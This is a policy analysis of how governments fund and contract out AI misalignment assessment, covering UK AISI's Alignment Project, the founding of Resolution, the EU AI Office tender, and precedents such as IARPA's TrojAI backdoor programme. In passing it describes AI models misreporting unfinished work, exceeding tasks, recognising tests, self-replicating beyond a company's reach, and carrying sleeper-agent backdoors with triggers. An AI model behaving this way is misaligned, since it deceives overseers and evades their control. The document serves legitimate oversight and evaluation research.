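Comparing the £27 million that UK AISI reported for the Alignment Project with hiring requires the full cost of employing a researcher, which includes salary, pension, offices, equipment and support staff. IFP estimates this cost by multiplying the salary by 1.8, a ratio taken from the accounts of US CAISI's parent agency. The table applies the same multiplier to AISI's pay bands. As a cruder check, the last row divides AISI's estimated annual budget of £60 million by its 200 staff.

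| Assumption | Full cost per person per year | Staff-years for £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, paid £70,000 | £126,000 | 214 |
| Level 5, paid £110,000 | £198,000 | 136 |
| Level 7, paid £145,000 | £261,000 | 103 |
| AISI's whole budget, divided by its staff | £300,000 | 90 |

The Level 5 budget would cover 136 staff-years, enough for 68 researchers to serve one two-year term each. That is more than half of AISI's current technical staff, if that staff is not much over 100. Computing would cost extra, except in the last row, where the budget includes it.

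The government could not really have made this exchange, because much of the £27 million was not its own. The British taxpayers' share, at most about £21 million, would buy 106 staff-years at the Level 5 cost. OpenAI gave part of the rest, and it could hardly have paid the salaries of officials who test its models without an obvious conflict of interest. AISI would also have struggled to find 68 more people able to do the work.

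Grants can also pay for research time more cheaply. The ELLIS Institute's project in Tübingen employs five full-time researchers for two years, or ten staff-years. Even if it received the Alignment Project's advertised maximum of £1 million, each staff-year would cost no more than £100,000, about half the cost of a Level 5 researcher at AISI. Universities pay less, and many of the people on such projects are doctoral students. But those researchers choose their own questions. For the same £1 million, AISI could employ two or three mid-level researchers for two years and assign them to test a new model as soon as it arrived.

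### The founding of Resolution

In May 2026 Irving announced that he would leave AISI and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had mixed feelings about leaving, that AISI had been his favourite job so far, and that he would continue to advise the institute. He also thought working there had become easier, because good results had persuaded the rest of government to give it more freedom. He invited experienced research directors to take over his job.

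In June he and some of his colleagues launched a non-profit called Sequent with Timaeus, a research group that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how AI models learn. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend and former colleague had launched a company called Sequent about a month before them, as they explained in *We're changing our name*.

Resolution wants to find principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in situations people control, such as tests, will also behave well in situations they don't. Assessors have to make this inference about every model. The founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue many at once, mostly by combining theory with experiments and using AI to automate much of the work. They aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many in Berkeley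 and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

The founders gave two reasons for not joining an AI company. They repeated Irving's complaint about the narrow range of safety work there, and they said they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, which is easier from outside. Neither reason obviously rules out working for a government. But an organisation with a large office in California and plans to raise $100–150 million at the start would be difficult to run from a British ministry.

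In July they raised more than that from a single donor. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, committed $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

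The whole grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the total for the Alignment Project, which the same team ran, and about twice AISI's estimated annual budget. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from opening for applications to announcing its winners, though the team had to choose among more than 800 proposals and account for public money.

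### Who is left at AISI

Resolution named three founders from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. It said that "more researchers" from the institute's alignment team had joined them, but not how many. At least five people therefore seem to have left AISI, but it is unclear whether the alignment team lost a few of its members or most of them. Hilton, the Head of Alignment, is not among the named founders.

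UK AISI has kept an alignment team. In October 2026, it was advertising for someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them. It was also recruiting for the separate Alignment Red Team and inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. AISI has not publicly named a new chief scientist. According to the June job advert, a Chief Research Officer is in charge of AISI's scientific direction, so whoever holds that post may have taken over much of Irving's job.

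Other senior people have changed jobs. In June, UK AISI listed four leaders with day-to-day roles: interim director Adam Beaumont, chief technology officer Jade Leung, Irving, and research director Chris Summerfield. By the end of September, three of the four had left those posts. Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont by 7 September, and Leung stepped back from full-time work for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November, AISI also listed Yarin Gal, an earlier research director, as former staff. An interim director is supposed to be temporary, and Irving and Leung both gave personal reasons, so this turnover is weak evidence that AISI pays too little. But new people still have to learn how to run the institute during an unusually busy year.

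AISI showed some signs of strain in September. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to answer its July request for a meeting. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI was dealing with its cyber incident and a change of director at the time, so a staff shortage is only one possible explanation.

### Did the state lose its experts or gain an adviser?

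One can see the founding of Resolution as purely a loss to the state, because the people who left had helped choose the Alignment Project's grants and had worked with the researchers who received them. AISI will have to rebuild the departed staff's unwritten knowledge of the funded projects to make good use of the results. The promised second funding round has not opened.

Resolution may also make it harder to replace them. It plans to hire experienced researchers and does not currently intend to train people who still need a lot of mentoring. AISI finds senior researchers the hardest to recruit, and Resolution has more money to offer them. Resolution's founders acknowledged that they might worsen the field's shortage of experienced researchers.

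A more hopeful view is that AISI helped to create an independent body that the government can now consult. The founders say that having worked together at AISI and Timaeus was one of their main reasons for joining forces. Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking for dangerous uses, so AISI's assessors will be able to read its work. It will probably do far more alignment research than the same people could have done in government, and it has set aside a small part of its grant to fund others. Many of AISI's researchers would have left anyway, given the two-year terms. It is probably better for the government that they went to a non-profit than to a company whose models AISI has to assess.

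A formal agreement with AISI would help settle the question, but neither of Resolution's two main announcements mentions one. The only known link is Irving's role as an adviser, which he could end whenever he chose. To be useful in an assessment, an agreement would have to cover several researchers, settle the paperwork in advance and commit them to work a set number of days at short notice. Resolution has its own reason to want parts of such an agreement, because it expects AI companies may require good security before sharing their most advanced models.

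The loss has probably hurt AISI's knowledge of outside research more than its testing. The Red Team still published its study of Mythos 5 in October, about four months after Resolution launched. But if a company argued next year that a mathematical result made its new model safe, AISI would have fewer people who could check the argument and might have to ask researchers in Berkeley for help.

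## What do governments get when they contract assessment out?

Britain has a well-staffed institute with almost no legal power over AI companies. The European Union started with legal power instead. Its AI Act allows the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose models for serious risks, and the Commission can then restrict a model's availability. The AI Office turned to contractors for help with the technical work.

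### The AI Office's €9 million tender

The AI Office invited bids in July 2025 and closed the competition on 25 August, as Werner (2025) reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The €9 million comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Commission divided the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing agents.

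The lot on loss of control is closest to misalignment. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by someone who works in EU procurement support, describes it as covering AI systems that become too autonomous, deceptive or hard to control. The lot is worth €1.8 million, about a fifth of the total. That would pay for roughly eight staff-years at the full cost of a Level 5 researcher at AISI, assuming about €1.15 to the pound. If the lot runs for three years, as at least one of the others does, the contractor could afford fewer than three such researchers at a time.

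The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets similar tasks for all five risk lots, though their scope varies. The contractor first holds workshops with AI Office staff to produce a risk model, an account of the steps by which an AI model could cause harm. A risk model for loss of control might begin with an agent that maintains a company's servers and end with the agent running copies of itself where the company cannot reach them. The workshops must also produce thresholds so that officials know which test results should worry them.

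The contractor then develops new tests that are "private to the Commission", adds suitable public ones, and writes a standard procedure and report template. The contractor must also carry out more complex evaluations, such as red-teaming, when the AI Office asks. It regularly briefs officials on new models, incidents and safety measures.

Keeping the tests private stops developers from training models on them, a risk with the tools that the Alignment Project's grantees plan to publish. But the notice does not settle who owns the code, whether the contractor may reuse its methods for another client, or who keeps the records of each test. Officials would need those records to re-examine a result if someone later found a flaw in the test.

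### Who won, and what they have delivered

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project to produce threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination, with several research organisations and academics. That project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

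| Lot | Value | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI leads |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Unclear |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Leader unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with others |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

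In November, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* that the consultancy Capgemini would lead a programme that could result in compulsory audits of powerful models before release. It is unclear whether this programme is the cyber lot or separate work.

SamuelK, whose firm helps organisations to bid, had complained that EU contracts for AI work usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork better than the subject. The known results only partly support this, since FAR.AI and its partners are specialists.

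No finished test or risk model from the tender seems to have become public by early December 2026. The contractors may well be on schedule, because the work had been under way for less than a year and the Commission wants to keep the new tests private. But outsiders can't judge a private test as they can a grantee's paper. Meanwhile, the AI Office has begun to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office will have to read the replies whether or not the contractors' tools are ready.

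### AISI's contracts

AISI has its own researchers but also contracts work out. Its largest known evaluations contract, worth £5 million, went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities in July 2025, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The contract covers models' cyber abilities and what they can do without human help. Eighteen organisations bid, and DSIT weighted quality at 70% and price at 20%. The contract's value is twice DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million, and the notice includes no reason for the increase. The same money could pay for about 25 staff-years at Level 5, if AISI could recruit the staff.

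Under an earlier contract, AISI paid a company called Smarter Society to run a fund for obtaining tests for dangerous capabilities from outside developers, as it wanted to "massively increase" its stock of them (DSIT, 2025). The £2.3 million price presumably includes the payments to those developers. The arrangement spared AISI's staff much of the administration, but it put another organisation between them and the people who knew how each test worked.

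Two smaller contracts were for advice. Faculty, a London AI company, worked on AISI's descriptions of possible attacks on models and of the safeguards against them, under DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024). SaferAI, a partner in the EU's tender, reviewed AISI's methods of assessing risk, according to a notice from DSIT (2025).

| Supplier | Task | Price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities | £5,000,000 | Not stated; signed 1 July 2025 |
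| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside tests | £2,300,000 | 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 |
| Faculty | Threat models for safeguards | £298,630 | 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 |
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's risk assessment methods | £63,543 | Not stated; signed 2 October 2025 |

The SaferAI review looks like good value. It cost about half as much as employing a Level 3 researcher for a year, and AISI's staff could not have provided an outside opinion on their own methods. AISI also has people who can tell whether SaferAI's criticisms are sound. METR is reviewing the July incident by agreement.

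None of the four contracts was mainly for testing a model's propensity to misbehave. Rethink Priorities' work comes closest, because a model must be able to act on its own to escape control, but it still measures capability. AISI therefore seems to pay contractors for advice and additional help with capability work, and to have its own staff run misalignment tests, such as its study of Mythos 5.

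### The problem of the informed buyer

A test for misalignment is hard to check, because a model can pass both a good test and a useless one. Many other purchases are much easier to check, even for buyers who don't know how to make them. An office manager, for example, can find out whether a new lift works by riding in it.

Suppose officials with no research experience order 100 scenarios to measure how often a model deceives its users. The contractor meets the specification by delivering all 100 on time with working software, and the model is honest in every one. An experienced assessor would still want to know whether the model recognised the scenarios as tests, and whether the same scenarios would detect deception in a model known to deceive. If the officials didn't know to ask for those checks, they probably won't notice that the report lacks them.

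Governments might also trust a single figure too much. Anthropic found a high rate of harmful action for Mythos 5.1, while AISI found a very low one in different scenarios. A contractor could have delivered either figure in good faith, and the government would need to understand how the scenarios differed.

The EU's tender makes this problem harder in one respect. For each risk, the same contractor helps to set the thresholds, builds the tests, writes the report template and tells officials about new developments. Giving these tasks to people who understand the risk is sensible, but anything they overlook at the start could be missed at every later stage. The AI Office has some protection because its staff take part in the workshops, the contractor must include public tests that other experts can criticise, and the software from the sixth lot may let officials run tests themselves.

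How much use the AI Office can make of these protections depends on its own staff. It was adding 38 people at the end of July 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), and the European Commission (2026) estimated in a recruitment notice that the office would have about 40 more openings in 2027. The office wants technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so it is unclear how many of the newcomers could check a contractor's experiment. Many will also arrive long after the contractors began. If absorptive capacity works in government as it does in firms, the AI Office would have learned more from the early workshops with those people present.

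On 27 November 2026, the AI Office asked outside experts to join a workshop on evaluators who work inside AI companies for long periods. The office's questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include what qualifications such evaluators need and who could grade them. Few people have done this kind of evaluation. A buyer that asks basic questions in public is in a better position than one that assumes it knows the answers, even if the questions could be a sign that the office doesn't yet know how to choose its experts.

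Even a small in-house team could do a lot to protect a large contract. It could train a model to deceive users in one particular way, give it to the contractor along with several ordinary models, and hold back part of the payment until the contractor's test found the deceptive one. A test that found this model might still miss other kinds of deception, so the team would need to vary the kind it trained in. This work requires similar skills to building the test, but far fewer people.

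### Few suppliers to choose from

A government without its own team also depends on suppliers being available. Eighteen organisations competed for AISI's contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities, but SaferAI was the only bidder for the review of AISI's methods. DSIT said it made a direct award because competition was absent "for technical reasons". If a supplier raises its price or loses interest, a government is likely to have fewer alternatives for more specialised work.

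The same specialists also work for several governments. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from US CAISI. Each contract presumably makes SecureBio better at the next, which benefits its customers, but the experience builds up at SecureBio, and each government has to pay again to use it. Some contractors also have ties to the AI companies whose models they test.

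### A framework for dividing the work

Governments do not have to choose one route for every test. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compare four ways to develop one:

- A government institute can do the work itself. This gives it the most independence and security, but it is expensive and does not help other evaluators to develop.
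- The institute can work jointly with contractors. It gains specialist skill and can supervise the work more easily than under a grant, but it has to spend time on coordination.
- It can give grants to outside groups, which are free to try experimental approaches and repeat each other's work. In exchange, it has less control over quality.
- AI companies can do the work, cheaply and with great expertise, but they benefit from a favourable result.

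The paper offers eight criteria for choosing among them. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, the urgency, and whether the developer of the test has a good reason to want the harm prevented. The other four concern the method: the access to the model it requires, its cost, the technical skill involved, and how easily someone else can verify that it works. A government first uses the criteria to rule out anyone who could not do the job. It then asks who among the rest would be quickest, who is independent enough, and whether officials would notice if the test did not work, which is the informed-buyer problem again.

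Part of this approach comes from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which studied nine systems of evaluation in a range of industries. Public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to be more involved where the risk was high and the information sensitive. Too much public involvement could make a system less efficient.

Thurnherr and colleagues would keep a test for detailed bioweapons instructions inside government, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests of cyber misuse that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests. Some of the 15 contributors work for SecureBio and Apollo Research, which could gain from a larger market for outside evaluations. However, the framework does not always favour outsiders,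 as the bioweapons example shows.

### Applying the criteria to a test for deception

The paper has no worked example for deception, and it defines evaluations as assessments of capabilities and safeguards, which leaves out propensity. Its criteria still help with deception tests, such as one that checks whether an agent tells its user it has finished a piece of safety research when it has deliberately left part of it undone. Evaluators give the agent work in a simulated laboratory, compare its final report with the files it produced, and read its chain of thought. They then repeat the task while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

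| Criterion | What this test requires | Whom that favours |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Experience of how models mislead people | AISI, AI companies, a few outside groups |
| Sensitive information | No state secrets, but private scenarios and a company's confidential model | Government, or a contractor bound to secrecy |
| Urgency | Results before each release | Government staff or a contractor |
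| Incentives | No benefit from a clean result | Anyone but the company |
| Access | Chain of thought and internal workings | The company, or someone it lets in |
| Cost | Realistic simulations and many long runs | A company or a well-funded public body |
| Technical skill | Interpretability as well as simulation | AI companies and a few research groups |
| Verification | A check against models known to deceive | Whoever can train such models and judge the results |

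No organisation is best on every row. The company has the access and the skill, but its incentives are wrong, and others would find it hard to detect a flaw in its assessment that favoured its model. A grant-funded group might lack access to unreleased models and would normally want to publish. An in-house team like AISI's Red Team could do most of the work, although suppressing a model's ability to recognise tests is still a research problem.

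Governments would do better to divide the test into parts. Government researchers would design the scenarios, decide what counts as deception and interpret the results. A contractor could build the simulated laboratory and the software to run it thousands of times, since officials can specify and check those fairly easily. Grants would support research on suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one already does in Tübingen. The company would have to give the government's researchers access to the model's internals, or carry out the suppression itself while they watched.

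A government without a research team could do less of this. It would probably do best to develop the test jointly with a contractor and put its own staff on the contractor's team, even though that is slower than buying a finished product. Someone who thought speed mattered most might prefer to buy the test now and learn from it later. The framework does not weight its criteria, so applying it cannot settle that disagreement.

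### What contracts do better than grants

The EU's contracts oblige its contractors to carry out complex evaluations on demand, which the Alignment Project's grantees don't have to do. This makes it much easier to get an expert's help at short notice, because the two sides have already agreed the terms. The AI Office would still need the developer's cooperation, or have to use its own legal powers, to get the contractor access to a confidential model.

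A contract can also set a deadline. Smarter Society and Faculty both had to finish by 31 March 2025, about five months after they started, whereas the Alignment Project's grants can last two years. These dates are only commitments, though, and don't confirm that the work was finished on time. Procurement notices list a price and a task but rarely indicate whether the work was good.

Confidentiality is also easier to arrange with contractors. A contractor can agree to build a secret test and give it to one customer, but an academic who needs publications to get a job might reasonably refuse.

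### What contracts do worse

These strengths become weaknesses when nobody knows what the finished product should look like. Officials can order a simulated office with 50 working tools, but they can't usefully set a deadline of next June for a reliable way to stop a model from recognising tests, because nobody knows whether it is possible. A contractor would have good reason to deliver something that met the wording of the order and to avoid ideas that might produce nothing. Grantees also have milestones, but they propose the research themselves, and other researchers may learn from a published failure. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider grants better for experimental work, but this is a judgement, and they do not compare the results of actual grants and contracts.

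The EU's tender allows some room for discovery, because the workshops come before the tests and the AI Office can order more work as it learns. But the €1.8 million has to cover all the contractor's tasks, which leaves little for research that might fail.

Contracts, at least short ones, are also a poor way to build lasting skill inside government. When Faculty's four-and-a-half-month contract ended, AISI had better threat models, but most of the experience of developing them stayed with Faculty. Officials could have gained more of that experience by working alongside Faculty's staff, though the published record does not show whether they did.

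Longer contracts can build more lasting expertise. In January 2026, the notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (Find a Tender, 2026) set out plans for a new centre at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The centre would develop better ways to evaluate AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and share what it learned with industry and other countries. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax and runs for four years from April 2026. This is closer to founding a research group than to ordering a product, and the expertise would stay in a national laboratory after the contract ended. AISI's assessors would still have to work closely with the centre to benefit from it, as they would with a grantee.

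## What do other public research programmes show?

Governments have paid outsiders to research difficult technical risks before, and some of those programmes have run long enough to have a track record. A fair way to judge each programme is to ask who could test something afterwards that they could not test before.

TrojAI, an American programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, is the closest precedent for the Alignment Project because official testers worked inside it from the start. Britain's Safeguarded AI and Canada's AI safety research programme are newer. Outside AI, research has supported the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety reviews since the 1970s.

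### Finding hidden backdoors in AI models

A backdoor, or Trojan, is behaviour that someone secretly builds into a model and appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, gave the example of a model that reads a stop sign as a yield sign when there is a yellow sticky note on it. Without the note, the model reads every sign correctly and passes ordinary tests.

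A misaligned model can present an assessor with the same difficulty, since it may behave well in every test and badly somewhere else. The main difference is that backdoors are planted on purpose, but in language models the two problems can look much alike. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes earlier research on "sleeper agents", models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against it sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

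The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019 and started it in 2020. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) says the programme was planned to last two years and was then extended. The last rounds of testing took place at the end of 2024. IARPA wanted tools that could inspect a finished model without information about how its developer had trained it. A government would lack the same information if it received a copy of a company's model without the training records.

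### How the testers ran a round

Four research teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton Labs and SRI International, built detectors. A separate group built the test models and scored the results. It consisted of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Sandia National Laboratories, and two university-run centres, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. NIST, the parent agency of US CAISI, ran the computers and the public leaderboard.

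In each detection round, the testers trained a set of models for one kind of task, such as recognising images, and planted backdoors in about half. They published some of the models, labelled to show which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors, and usually kept two other groups secret. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained program, which ran on the first secret group without internet access or help from researchers and estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they might have used their scores to tune their detectors to these secret models. The testers used the second secret group to check for this.

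Between June 2020 and December 2024, the testers produced 27 sets containing 19,264 models. The first set held 1,200 image classifiers. Later sets included models that process language, detect objects, move through simulated worlds, or spot malware. The testers also made the task harder by publishing fewer examples, in some rounds only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

They also had to learn how to score the detectors. At first they used cross-entropy, which penalises a detector by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. A detector that was 99.9% sure a clean model had a backdoor received three times the penalty of one that was 90% sure, although both had made the same mistake. The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' stated confidence, which did nothing to improve detection. NIST eventually switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance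 that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Officials who had written a cross-entropy target into a contract could have paid for much of this adjustment without knowing it.

### What the detectors could and could not find

The teams made progress quickly, and several met the first-round target on models they had never seen, as NIST's testers announced in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). Over the following years, most of the work settled on two methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the numbers inside a model. It is quick but becomes less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computing but was probably the more successful method in the competition, especially on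 the larger models of later rounds.

Many detectors worked only on the kind of model they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from each of three early image rounds on models from the other two, some that had done well in their own round did badly, though one team's entries generalised better with each round. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors could handle a different model architecture but did badly when the testers changed how they trained the model, such as the number of passes it made over its training data. A government that uses planted faults to check a contractor's test therefore has good reason to keep varying the faults.

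TrojAI's testers could start on large language models only after Meta released its LLaMA models in 2023, and just 194 of the programme's 19,264 models belong to the language-model rounds. In a round that began in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams got perfect scores on 12 secret models. When the testers then tried the same detectors on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, scores fell, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing.

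That experiment used only a dozen weakly backdoored models, and a similar one with smaller language models showed a milder effect, a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Still, weak backdoors resemble misalignment more closely than strong ones do. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about one in five runs of AISI's cyber test, and other kinds of misbehaviour may be much rarer.

The perfect scores are also partly due to how the testers made the models. Training a large language model from scratch costs too much, so they altered public ones. This made detection considerably easier, because a detector could compare the altered model with the clean original. An assessor who receives a company's new model has no clean original for comparison.

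Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. The testers scored repairs by *fidelity*:

*fidelity = share of the backdoor's success rate removed × share of normal performance kept*

In a snapshot of results from the last language-model repair round, the best entry scored 0.52 out of 1. An entry that appears to be the sample program NIST gave the teams as a template scored 0.45.

The finding most directly relevant to misalignment came by accident. Detectors kept raising false alarms on clean models, and some of these alarms pointed to real weaknesses that nobody had planted. For instance, a model that has only seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such faults "natural Trojans" and think that some of the programme's methods could help find safety flaws in general. Natural Trojans are much simpler than the motivated reasoning AISI found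 in Mythos 5, but both arose unintentionally.

The final report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because a trigger can now be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. It lists gaps in the programme that include larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and agents, which are the systems a government would now most want to assess.

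### What TrojAI left behind

TrojAI's teams published more than 150 papers. NIST has put its test models online for anyone to use, and Reese told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the programme, had used the data to develop a defence for AI agents. Under NIST's *License*, its staff may also run the teams' submitted detectors in internal, unpublished experiments.

TrojAI most clearly improved the skills of its testers. When the programme began, research on backdoors was at a very early stage. By the end, NIST's staff and their partners had built backdoored models in half a dozen fields, worked out which scores were misleading, and evaluated other people's detectors without relying on the developers' claims. They would have learned much of this even if every detector had failed, because they had to build the tests either way.

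It is harder to establish how much of that skill remains in government. NIST's *Michael Paul Majurski* page still lists the first-named NIST tester as a federal employee, but one person's career is weak evidence about a whole team.

There is less evidence that anyone in government uses the detectors. The final report's discussion of TrojAI's impact on government names no agency that has adopted one, although intelligence agencies might not disclose it. The report recommends that organisations set up a red team or a certification body. Reese hoped that someone would found an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models, a reference to the American company that certifies electrical goods, which suggests that no such body for AI existed at the time. According to NIST, US CAISI has since compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on performance, cost and security. The DeepSeek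 models are foreign and anyone can download them, which makes them obvious candidates for a backdoor scan, but it is unclear whether the centre did one.

The follow-up to TrojAI is also uncertain. Reese and colleagues wrote that the programme seemed to be "ending too soon", but expected other programmes at IARPA and its military counterpart, DARPA, to continue the work. According to *Rick Muller* (Edwards, 2025), IARPA's then director said in May 2025 that its next AI security programme would concentrate on large language models. In April 2026, under a different director, IARPA announced five new AI programmes. It described them as ways to extract intelligence from sources such as satellite imagery and online video, and did not describe any of them as a search for backdoors (IARPA, 2026).

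### Safeguarded AI changed its product

ARIA, the British research agency, originally centred its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme on a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of their effects and allow only those it could show to be safe enough. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page promised safety standards for advanced AI and noted how little research had gone into quantitative guarantees. The plan could have helped assessors a great deal, because an official could have examined the gatekeeper's guarantee, which is easier than working out what a model tends to do.

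ARIA has since changed the programme. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than the agency expected, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, from training AI models to building mathematical tools. The current *Safeguarded AI* page describes a new goal of having fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems.

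Suppose an AI model writes new control software for a power station. If ARIA's tools work, the operator could prove that the software never opens two particular valves at once, even if the model that wrote it was misaligned. Such a proof would limit the damage a misaligned model could cause, much as AI control does, but it would not reveal the misalignment. The tools would give engineers a new way to check software, and it is not clear that any government assessor uses them yet.

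ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* presents changes of this kind as a strength because they let programmes keep pace with the technology. This is reasonable, since a funder that insisted on a five-year-old plan for AI would waste much of its money. But officials who had been counting on the gatekeeper would now need an alternative. No assessor had ordered the gatekeeper, so ARIA could make the change without asking whether any assessor needed it.

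### Canada's programme at arm's length

The Canadian AI Safety Institute gets much of its research from CIFAR, a research charity that calls its programme the "independent scientific research engine" of the government's institute. The agreement is worth 27 million Canadian dollars from November 2024 to March 2029, according to the government's record in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The government expects it to produce knowledge for policymakers and to develop and retain skilled people, among other results. The Alignment Project's application guidance contained no comparable commitment on skilled people.

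CIFAR's first ten grants, in June 2025, were worth C$100,000 each for one year, and each could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. They could have given as many as 20 people a year's experience in AI safety. CIFAR then funded four Canadian teams in the Alignment Project, with C$165,000 each for a year, for projects that draw on game theory, statistics and physics, according to Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. These grants total C$660,000, so the million in the title presumably allows for extensions. They amount to about 2% of the Alignment Project's budget in their first year.

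Most of the programme's other work seems further from misalignment. In *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the programme's co-directors said they would begin with known and emerging risks and leave longer-term threats to human survival for later. The highlights in CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) include a system for detecting disinformation campaigns and work on the dangers of companion chatbots.

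The same review includes a study of 11 leading models by the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto. The study is the part of the programme most like a government assessment, although it measured reliability and accuracy, which are easier to test than a hidden tendency. Officials can ask Vector's researchers for advice and read what they publish, but it is unclear how many people at the government's own institute could repeat the study on a new model.

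### How a nuclear regulator keeps its skill

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether companies may build and run nuclear reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1974 and gave it a research office in the same law. The office can do or contract for any research the Commission considers necessary for licensing, and other federal agencies must provide research services when the Commission asks (OpenJurist, *42 USC 5845*).

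One of the office's main tasks is confirmatory analysis, which means independently checking a company's calculations. A company applying for a licence might submit a calculation of how hot the fuel would get if a cooling pipe broke. The regulator can run its own calculation on separate computer code and ask the company to explain any difference. NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research* lists developing and maintaining those codes among the office's duties. An assessor who can only read an AI company's report on its own model cannot make this kind of independent check.

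The Energy Department's national laboratories do most of this research for the Commission, with some help from universities and private firms, according to another account by the NRC. But the Commission's research office has staff with broad scientific knowledge, so they can judge the results. Cohen and Levinthal's work on firms would support a similar arrangement.

The laboratories also work directly on the regulator's cases. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a project in which its specialists help review nuclear fuel licence applications, and prepare and teach courses for the officials responsible for them. It lists the officials' professional growth among the benefits. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has supported reactor licensing since the 1980s, according to its *Reactor Licensing*. Sandia, one of the testers in TrojAI, has a standing agreement to give the regulator technical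 help. The Alignment Project's grantees are not required to help a regulator in these ways.

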